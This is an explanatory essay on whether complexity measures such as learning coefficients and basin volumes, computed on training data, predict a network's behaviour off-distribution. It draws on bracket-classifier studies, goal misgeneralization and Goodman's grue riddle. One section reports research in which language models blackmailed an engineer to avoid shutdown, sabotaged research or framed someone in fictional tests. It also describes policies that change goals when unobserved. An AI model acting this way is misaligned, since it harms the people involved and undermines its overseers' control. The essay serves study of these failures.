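# Why complexity measured on training data may not fix behavior outside the training distribution

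## What do learning coefficients and basin volumes measure?

Learning coefficients and basin volumes both measure how simple a trained neural network is by how far its weights can change before its performance on the training data suffers. The more settings of the weights that do nearly as well as the trained ones, the simpler the network is considered to be. The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Basin volume grew out of an older observation in deep learning that networks in wide, flat regions of low loss tend to predict better on new data.

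The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory over about two decades with a few students and collaborators. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet recounts that alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, took up the theory around 2023 because they hoped it would explain how networks with equal training scores come to behave differently afterwards.

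### Weights, loss and the training distribution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The symbol w stands for all the weights together, as a point in a space with d dimensions, one per weight. Training adjusts w to lower the loss on inputs with known correct outputs. The loss is large when the network predicts badly. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct output, so it is 0 when that probability is 1 and about 0.69 when it is 0.5.

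The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the inputs and their correct outputs come. L(w) is the average loss over that whole distribution, and Lₙ(w) is the average loss over the n training examples. The support of the distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. An off-support input has probability zero and adds nothing to L(w), whereas a rare input still adds a little. The looser term "off-distribution" covers both inputs that are absent from training and inputs that are much rarer in training than in use.

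Even the best weights usually have some loss, since the correct output may be partly random (the next word of a sentence, for example). The theory works with the excess loss K(w), which is L(w) minus the loss of the best weights. The weights with K(w) = 0 form the zero-loss set. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) defines a problem as regular if the zero-loss set is a single point and the loss curves upward from it in every direction, and as singular otherwise. For neural networks, the zero-loss set is typically made of curves and surfaces, which may cross each other.

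Bayesian statistics adds a prior, a probability distribution over weights before seeing any data. In deep learning, the distribution of starting weights often serves as the prior. The posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, is the prior multiplied at each w by exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) and rescaled to total one. Weights that fit the data badly lose their share of the probability exponentially fast as n grows, and weights that fit equally well keep their relative probabilities from the prior.

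### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the prior-weighted volume of all the weights with K(w) ≤ ε. It shrinks as ε does, and the learning coefficient λ is the exponent that describes how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and d. Watanabe proved that this form holds whenever K is a real-analytic function of the weights (one that equals a power series near every point) and the prior is smooth and positive. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so good weights are more plentiful and the solution is simpler.

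A single weight w, spread uniformly between −1 and 1, illustrates the definition. If K = w², then K ≤ ε when |w| ≤ √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, then K ≤ ε when |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long, a tenfold difference. At ε = 0.00000001 they are 0.0002 and 0.02 long, a hundredfold difference.

With two weights the geometry gets more interesting. All the volumes below are for small ε and leave out the uniform prior's constant.

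| Excess loss | Volume with K ≤ ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 2ε^(1/2)·(log(1/ε) + 2) | 1/2 | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 |

The loss a² + b² is lowest at a single point, and the low-loss weights form a small disc around it. The loss a²b² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss weights form a thin cross around the two axes. The crossing produces the logarithm and the multiplicity of 2.

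Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret λ, without geometry, as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small permitted error is halved. For K = w², that is half a bit.

In the general case, a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka in algebraic geometry shows that a suitable change of coordinates turns any analytic K, locally, into a product of even powers of the coordinates. These coordinates are hard to find, but once they are known, λ can be computed from them. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives λ as the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k), where 2k is the power of a coordinate in K and h is its power in the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume. With no stretching (h = 0), w² gives 1/2 and w⁴ gives 1/4, as before.

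### Why networks fall below d/2

In a regular problem with d weights, K near its minimum is approximately a sum of d squares, each multiplied by a positive curvature. The weights with K ≤ ε fill an ellipsoid whose radii are all proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. The curvatures affect c but not λ.

Neural networks depart from this pattern because they are degenerate, meaning that many changes to their weights leave the loss unchanged or nearly so. The simplest case is a flat direction, along which the training loss does not change at all. If a network has ten weights but its loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares, two weights are free and λ is 8/2 = 4 instead of 5 (Murfet's example, from the AXRP interview). Real networks have such freedom for several reasons. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything.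 With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive signals and blocks negative ones, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged.

Counting free directions is not enough, though. The loss w⁴ has no curvature at w = 0, so counting only curved directions gives it an effective dimension of zero, even though the loss depends on w. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory essay, uses a case of this kind to motivate the volume definition. (RLCT, short for real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for λ.) Some papers, such as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), therefore treat 2λ as an effective number of weights, which is 1/2 for w⁴.

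Exact learning coefficients are known for only a few architectures. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), Miki Aoyagi, partly in joint work with Watanabe, found the values for reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, and values or upper bounds for several three-layer networks. The paper adds an upper bound for three-layer networks with any analytic activation. For deep nonlinear networks of practical size, researchers have to estimate the coefficient.

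Researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which is the exponent found as before but with V(ε) restricted to a small ball around a particular solution w*, where no weights in the ball have lower loss than w*. The same restricted volume gives the local multiplicity. Different points of the zero-loss set can have different local coefficients, and the global λ is the smallest of them.

### Free energy and the choice among solutions

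Free energy is minus the logarithm of the posterior's unnormalized mass in a region of weights. To find it for a region U, integrate prior × exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over U, take the logarithm and change the sign. Lower free energy means a more probable region. For a small region around a solution w*, with local coefficient λ and multiplicity m, Watanabe's expansion is

F = n·Lₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that stays bounded.

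The last term is random because it depends on the sample, although people often call it a constant. The proof assumes analyticity and a condition relating the variance of the log-likelihood ratio to its mean near the best weights.

A rough argument explains the λ. The factor exp(−n·K(w)) is close to 1 when K is well below 1/n and negligible when K is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly the volume of weights with K ≤ 1/n, which is c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1) by the volume law. The negative logarithm of this volume is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, up to a constant.

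Now compare two solutions A and B. The logarithm of the posterior odds of A over B is the free energy of B minus that of A, which to leading order is

n·(Lₙ(B) − Lₙ(A)) + (λ(B) − λ(A))·log n.

If the losses are equal, only the second part remains, and the odds for A grow like n raised to the power λ(B) − λ(A). If A's coefficient is lower by 2, the odds for A at a thousand examples are about a million to one, up to a factor that does not grow with n (or grows only like a power of log n, if the multiplicities differ). Among solutions of equal loss, the posterior therefore favors the one with the lower local learning coefficient, which is called internal model selection. If λ and m both match, the bounded terms determine the odds.

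With limited data, the posterior can favor a simpler solution over a more accurate one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has slightly lower loss. The posterior favors the simple one as long as n/log n, where n is the number of training examples, is smaller than the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. With a gap of 10 in λ and 0.01 in loss, that holds up to roughly 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that developers may get a simplification of the behavior they intended even when their data single out that behavior.

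All of this concerns the posterior, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss downhill from a random start. Gradient descent may pick solutions in proportion to their posterior mass, but Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning* that this hypothesis has some support but is unproven.

The theorem that gave λ its name is also limited to new data from the training distribution. On such data, a Bayesian who averages predictions over the posterior has an expected error about λ/n above the best possible. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that nothing in the theory ensures that the selected solution carries out the intended behavior rather than a shortcut that matches it in training.

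### Estimating λ by sampling near a solution

Computing λ from its definition requires measuring a volume in millions of dimensions, as ε goes to zero, under a distribution that nobody knows exactly. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) showed how to estimate λ when the true distribution is unknown. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to single solutions of large networks.

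1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Draw random weights nearby, with density proportional to exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²). The factor β = 1/log n softens the influence of the data, and γ sets the strength of a spring that keeps the samples close to w*.
3. Average the loss of the samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the difference by nβ.

The result estimates λ(w*). If V(ε) grows like ε^λ, the density of weights with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Sampling multiplies this density by exp(−nβε), and the average of ε under the resulting distribution is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ recovers λ. For K = w², the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), so nβ times the average of w² is 1/2, which is the correct λ.

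The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is gradient descent on small batches of data, with the pull of the spring and random noise added at every step. Small batches reduce the computation but remove the formal guarantee of unbiased samples, so the sampler's accuracy has to be tested. Furman and Lau tested it on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and its estimates matched Aoyagi's formula, although the formula gives the global coefficient and they measured the local one at a randomly chosen solution. In small ReLU networks it agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset. No such check exists for large nonlinear networks, and the estimate also depends on the choice of γ.

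There is evidence that estimated learning coefficients are related to test accuracy. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, which engineers already knew to help, the estimates fell and accuracy on test images rose, even though most runs reached nearly zero training loss. The test images came from the same source as the training images.

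### Basin volume at a fixed threshold

Basin volume is the prior-weighted volume of the region of weights around a solution where the excess loss stays below a fixed threshold, such as 0.01. The learning coefficient λ is the rate at which this volume shrinks as the threshold approaches zero.

The learning coefficient λ and basin volume can rank solutions in opposite orders. For example, K = 1,000,000·w⁴ has a lower λ than K = w², 1/4 against 1/2. But at a threshold of ε = 0.01, the basin of w² extends to |w| = 0.1 and the basin of 1,000,000·w⁴ only to |w| = 0.01, so the solution with the higher λ has ten times the volume. The two basins are equally wide at ε = 0.000001, and below that the order flips. λ describes how volume scales as ε approaches zero, and a real network with a finite amount of data need not be near that limit. Volume depends on curvature and on the chosen threshold.

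Volume also depends on how the network is parameterized. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes, but it can change the volume around its weights. Lau and colleagues prove that the local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, weight volume by the distribution of starting weights, so that it becomes the probability that a randomly drawn network falls in the neighborhood of the trained one. Unweighted volume is often infinite. For example, some pixels in their set of handwritten digits are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the network's outputs on those images. Instead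 of the loss, they mostly use a stricter measure, the average divergence between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original, which requires inputs but no correct answers. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 of the trained one by this measure at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

To estimate such a volume, one picks random directions from the solution, walks along each until the threshold is crossed, and averages the distances raised to the power d. In high dimensions the estimate is almost always far too small, because a few very long directions hold most of the volume and random sampling misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling more heavily in directions that appear flat from the optimizer's records. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that the method still covers only the part of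 the basin that straight lines from the center can reach, and that a random direction that lines up with a flat axis by chance can make a small basin look large.

### Two rules for brackets

The running example is a small task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of round brackets True or False. There are two competing rules for choosing the label.

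- **Equal-Count** labels a string True if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nested** labels it True if, in addition, no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it, so that every bracket closes properly.

If an opening bracket is a step up and a closing bracket is a step down, Equal-Count requires the path to end at the height where it started, and Nested also requires it never to dip below that height. Of the six strings of length four with two brackets of each kind, `(())` and `()()` satisfy both rules. The other four, `())(`, `)(()`, `)()(` and `))((`, satisfy only Equal-Count. Longer strings with equal counts are less likely to nest by chance, and at length twenty only one in eleven does.

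The training data leave out every string on which the rules disagree. Half of the million training strings satisfy both rules, and the other half, such as `()))`, satisfy neither, so a network can follow either rule and classify all of them correctly. The excluded strings are strictly off-support, meaning they have probability zero under the training distribution. Li and colleagues tested networks on a thousand of these strings and scored the answers by the Nested rule, so a pure Nested network gets 100 percent and a pure Equal-Count network gets 0. Their 270 networks, with one to three layers, all reached at least 99 percent accuracy on fresh strings of the training kind, but on the excluded strings some were closer to the Nested rule and others to the Equal-Count rule.

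Wang and Murfet, who later used the task to steer networks by changing the data, treat the two rules as solutions with equal loss. This is a slight idealization, because no finite weights bring a logarithmic loss to exactly zero.

The excess loss K(w) is a sum over inputs, each weighted by its probability in training. The string `))((` has probability zero, so a network's answer on it does not affect K. λ, the leading terms of the free energy, and any basin volume that uses the training loss depend only on K and the prior. These measures could still differ between a network that tracks bracket depth and one that compares two totals, because the first has to do something the second does not, and that could affect how tightly the training strings constrain its weights.

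The same problem arises in cases with higher stakes than the brackets example. Levine describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran to the right. A network's learned goal, as used here, is the objective that best describes its behavior on training and new inputs together. The network need not represent any goal internally. "Reach the coin" and "go right" are different learned goals that earn the same score on every training level. Can a measure of simplicity computed only on training inputs distinguish networks with different learned goals, and can it predict which goal training will produce?

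## How often do networks that match in training behave differently elsewhere?

In the bracket task, networks that matched in training often behaved differently elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on strings where the two rules agree, and every network labeled at least 99 percent of new strings of that type correctly. On the one thousand excluded strings, 66 networks answered True every time, as Equal-Count requires, and only three answered False every time, as Nested requires. Most of the others gave mixed answers.

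### What the bracket networks learned

The networks were small, with 53,000 to 153,000 weights. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three) and the number of attention heads per layer (two or four). An attention head is the part of a transformer that selects which positions in the input to draw information from. They also varied the strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training. For each of the 18 combinations of these settings, they trained 15 networks, using five random sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. They trained each network on the same 200,000 distinct strings, going through them five times.

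Scores on the excluded strings, on a scale from 0 (pure Equal-Count) to 100 (pure Nested), have a large peak near 0 and a smaller one near 90. A network's depth strongly affects its score.

| Layers | Networks | Score of exactly 0 | Score of 90 or more | Any other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 72 |

None of the one-layer networks learned Nested. Two-layer networks tended to learn it, and only 2 percent scored below 20. Three-layer networks had scores across the whole range.

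Li and colleagues take the clustering as evidence that networks follow one rule or another and not a blend. The counts fit that view only loosely, since they imply that more than half of the networks scored between 10 and 90. Li and colleagues also checked when each network settled on a rule, meaning that its score stayed at or below 20, or at or above 80, for practically all the rest of training. Only 53 percent did.

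Eighteen networks followed a third rule that nobody had designed into the task. They labeled an excluded string True if its first bracket was an opening one and False otherwise, which gives a score of about 55 because about 55 percent of the excluded strings start with a closing bracket. This rule mislabels half of the negative training strings, so the networks must have had another mechanism that classified the training strings correctly but was overridden by the first-bracket rule on the excluded ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the strings they saw. All eighteen networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay. With weight decay, all 60 one-layer networks followed Equal-Count.

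This outcome is a problem for predicting generalization by comparing the simplicity of a few candidate rules, because networks may learn a rule that is not among them. Comparing only Nested with Equal-Count would have left out the rule that 18 of the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay applied.

The effect of weight decay also depended on depth, moving three-layer networks toward Equal-Count and two-layer networks toward Nested. At the strongest setting, every two-layer network was on the Nested side. The number of attention heads had no detectable effect. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the architecture and training settings. For comparison, they trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, and every LSTM that learned the training task scored above 60.

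Li and colleagues also found that changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights or the order of the data, often moved the score by 10 points or more, and by over 90 in the most extreme case. The order of the data mattered about as much as the starting weights. Networks that ended up near Nested often got there long after they had mastered the training strings, so a single network's behavior could change while its training accuracy stayed the same.

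### What the training strings reveal

The networks' internals on training strings gave some indication of how they would behave on the excluded ones. In some two- and three-layer networks, Li and colleagues found attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Of the networks with such a head, 96 percent scored above 50 on the excluded strings, but only 68 percent of the networks that scored above 50 had one.

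They also tried to predict which unseen networks would land in the Nested cluster. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranked a random Nested network above a random other one, so 0.5 is chance. When the predictor had already seen networks with the same training settings (depth, width and weight decay), it scored 0.95 using those settings alone and 0.85 using the attention heads. For settings it had not seen, the scores fell to 0.54 using the settings and 0.73 using the heads. Training settings are therefore very useful for prediction if many networks have already been trained with them, which is rarely possible with a large model.

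The heads did not always cause the behavior they predicted. Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which removes any pattern. Accuracy on training-type strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but behavior on the excluded strings changed substantially. Networks moved toward or away from Nested depending on which type of bracket-tracking head they had. So a small difference in training accuracy can accompany a large difference in behavior elsewhere, within one set of weights as well as between separately trained networks.

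### How closely do the networks match?

Two networks described as having "equal training performance" may have exactly the same training loss, nearly the same training loss, or only the same score on the tests someone ran. The distinction matters for measures such as the learning coefficient λ, because in the free energy a difference in λ trades off against n times the difference in loss.

The bracket networks match only approximately in training. A network can get 1 percent of strings wrong and still pass the 99 percent threshold. On each string it gets wrong, it gave the correct label less than half the probability, so its loss there is at least 0.69, and 1 percent of errors adds at least 0.0069 to the average loss. If another network has almost no loss, then over 200,000 distinct training strings the difference contributes at least 0.0069 × 200,000, or about 1,400, to the logarithm of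 the posterior odds. A difference in λ contributes only log(200,000), about 12, per unit, so the worse network would need a λ lower by more than 110 to make up for its errors. Most of the 270 networks may well have losses closer than this, but we can't tell from their accuracy, and even two networks with perfect accuracy can differ in loss if one is more confident.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues analyzed 79 more closely matched language models that turn English statements into questions. The models shared one architecture, with six layers and about 19 million weights, and differed essentially only in random seed. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the one belonging to the main clause, so a model could succeed by moving either the first auxiliary or the main-clause auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't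 sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", and moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

All 79 models had perfect accuracy on new sentences of the training kind, yet they split into two clusters on sentences like the one about the dog. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that 53 leaned toward moving the main auxiliary and 26 did not. Because the training recipe was the same for every model, the split is strong evidence that the seed can determine which rule a model learns. The models were matched only in accuracy, though, so their losses may have differed.

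Rules written on paper can easily have exactly equal loss, as the two bracket rules do, but trained networks only approximate such rules, so exact ties between independently trained networks are hard to find. Exact ties do arise when part of a network has no effect on any training input, like the weights attached to pixels that are blank in every training image of a digit. Changing those weights can still change the answer on an image with ink in those pixels.

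### Earlier evidence

Well before the bracket study, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) documented the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. To test for this, they trained image classifiers, medical-imaging systems, language models and predictors based on patient records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which compare performance across subgroups, on shifted data such as noisier images, or on altered versions of a single input. In all four areas, networks that did about equally well on ordinary test data performed differently on the stress tests.

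D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behavior. In one case they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the best network on those images would use them, and retraining with a new seed would be expected to reproduce the fault. With underspecification, a network that behaves as intended may do just as well in training, but nothing in the procedure selects it over the others. Underspecification therefore shows up as disagreement between identically trained networks, whereas a conflict between the training data and the intended use would make them all fail in the same way.

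Also in 2020, R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported that copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed did about equally well on the usual test set but varied widely on a test of syntax. The networks in this study and in that of D'Amour and colleagues performed nearly equally on held-out data, but neither study establishes that their training losses were the same.

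In the coin game, an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards on every training level. Levels with the coin anywhere but the right end had probability zero in training, like the excluded bracket strings. The experiment shows that training can produce the unintended goal when the reward does not distinguish the two. It does not measure how often agents with equal scores end up with different goals, which would require a count like the one for the bracket networks.

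Variation between seeds also makes systems harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, in medical imaging, this variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

### Alignment training in large language models

The recent evidence on large language models mostly concerns equal scores on particular tests, the weakest of the three kinds of match. The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers had found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in fictional scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behavior from Claude Sonnet 4 with further training. Their test averaged the rate of misbehavior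 over three scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The first training set, about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptation in very similar scenarios, only lowered the rate from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this text.

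Then they tried conversations quite different from the test, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations brought the same improvement as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, the rate was 19 percent.

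The two ways of training led to nearly the same test score, but the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on test-like scenarios on a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar contrast between released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

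Other training data also changed behavior well beyond its subject matter. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.

This is strong evidence that a good test score does not determine behavior elsewhere, but it is not evidence about networks with equal training loss. The models had different training data, so each had its own loss function, and their learning coefficients would not be directly comparable. Differences in behavior are also less surprising when the training data differ than when only the seed does. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests cover a limited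 set of failures.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful overall. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an expert assessment without a measured rate. It does not contradict the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many variants of their data before finding the ones that transferred best. Their first attempt, on scenarios very much like the test, barely worked.

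Some results show better transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent proposed a method, trained the target model with it for about half an hour, and used the model's safety benchmark scores to improve the method. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

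Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure and tested whether each fix carried over to other measurements of misbehavior. Their result is therefore encouraging for known problems. It has less bearing on a model that does well on every available test but pursues a different goal in a situation none of the tests include.

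## Why does finite data leave the learned goal open?

Any finite record of behavior is consistent with more than one prediction about what comes next. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened this old observation into his "new riddle of induction" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). His example concerns the color of emeralds, but the same reasoning applies to a network and its training data.

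### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Let t be a future date, such as the first day of 2100. An object is "grue", a word Goodman invented, if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. No emerald has to change color to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses disagree about the color of every emerald not examined before t.

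In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, and that any attempt to justify the habit is circular. Goodman raised a further problem, this one for the standard account of confirmation, on which each positive instance of a generalization lends it some support. Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, credits Goodman with an informal proof that this account is at best incomplete, because the same emeralds are positive instances of the grue hypothesis and nobody thinks they support it. Goodman called a predicate projectible if we may carry it over from examined cases to new ones. The riddle is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

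Whether green seems simpler than grue depends on which words are basic. If "green" and "blue" are basic, the definition of grue contains a date and the definition of green does not. Goodman added a second word, "bleen", for an object that is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, it is the definition of green that contains a date: an object is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, the two languages are symmetrical in all their syntactic and semantic properties, so no syntactic or semantic test can separate the projectible predicates from the rest.

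### Replies to the riddle

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, which depends on how often people have used a predicate, or words that pick out the same things, in past predictions. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue". When two conflicting hypotheses have the same track record, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if some observations support it, none contradicts it, some cases remain unexamined, and it overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. The theory describes how people choose predicates but does not ultimately justify the choice. It also does not choose between conflicting hypotheses whose predicates are equally entrenched, which Goodman classed as nonprojectible. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* rejects the theory as an inadequate solution.

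W. V. Quine, in his 1969 essay on natural kinds, appealed to similarity instead. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue emeralds of which only one is green. Quine could not analyze similarity in logical terms. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he presumes that natural selection gave people their sense of similarity, insofar as that sense fits the regularities of nature, and that science later revises it. Neural networks did not evolve by natural selection, so the things they treat as similar need not be the things we do.

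Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist, tried to describe similarity geometrically. In his conceptual spaces, each color is a point with a hue, a saturation and a brightness, and similar colors lie close together. A natural property is a convex region, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its points. If we add time as a dimension, green is still convex. Grue is not, because it covers the green region before t and the blue region afterward, so a line between an early grue point and a late one can leave the grue region.

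Scholz notes that convexity is necessary but not sufficient for a property to be natural. The non-black region is convex too, but "non-black" does not seem a natural property. In *Natural predicates and topological structures of conceptual spaces* (1993), Mormann argues that for many color spaces convexity is ill-defined and unstable. On a color circle, for example, two equally short paths connect opposite hues, so "between" has no single meaning. Convexity also depends on which dimensions are chosen. In a space whose color axis ran from grue to bleen, the grue region would be convex and the green one would not. Scholz's main objection is that convexity describes how people sort things and justifies that sorting only by its past success, a justification Hume and Goodman could already give. Scholz thinks a better answer needs natural divisions in the world itself.

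In Bayesian reasoning, the choice between green and grue depends on the prior. Until t, both hypotheses give each observation of a green emerald the same probability, so the observations cannot change their relative odds. If green starts out a thousand times more probable than grue, it will still be a thousand times more probable after ten million emeralds. *Goodman's Paradox*, a study of the riddle in formal inductive logic, finds that the two hypotheses get the same probability no matter how detailed the information supplied. Assuming exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations does not matter, gives no better reason to prefer green. The study also describes imaginary cases in which background knowledge makes "grue" the reasonable predicate to project. A gardener who knows that a crop ripens in August will expect fruit picked before then to be green and fruit picked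 later to be red, no matter how many green ones have already been picked.

### From colors to goals

The policies "do A" and "do A until condition C holds, then do B" are analogous to "green" and "grue". If C never held during training, the two policies behave identically on the training data. C could be a date, a phrase in the input, or a sign that nobody is checking the output. In the bracket task, C holds when a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but they do not nest correctly. In the coin game, C holds when the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end.

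A large enough training sample will eventually include C if C is merely rare, but no sample will include it if C is off-support. If C has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each example, 200,000 independent examples will miss it about 82 percent of the time, and ten million will miss it about 0.005 percent of the time. Developers can also add examples of C on purpose, which settles what the network should do under C but leaves open what it should do under every other condition missing from the data.

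Choosing between possible goals is in one respect harder than choosing between "green" and "grue" to describe emeralds. Everyone agrees that "green" is the normal predicate, but "reach the coin" and "go right" are both ordinary objectives that a person could have. The same is true of Nested and Equal-Count. A criterion that excluded every grue-like predicate would therefore not choose between the two options in either pair.

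### Inferring preferences from complete behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an agent's preferences would be open even if we knew everything it would do in every situation. The paper considers an AI system that watches people to learn what they want. It models a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner covers all of the person's skill, bias and irrationality. The AI sees all of the person's behavior and has to infer both parts.

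Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function fits any behavior, since the planner could ignore the reward. If an AI then acts on its best guess, there is always some reward function under which its result falls short of the best possible one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behavior also generates it, with one short extra step, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit:

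- a planner that always produces the observed behavior, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1.

Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair of reward and planner from the same pair with both reversed. An agent that runs to the right may want to be at the right-hand end and plan well, or it may want to avoid that end and always pick the worst action by its own standards. Both pairs produce the same behavior, and the reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

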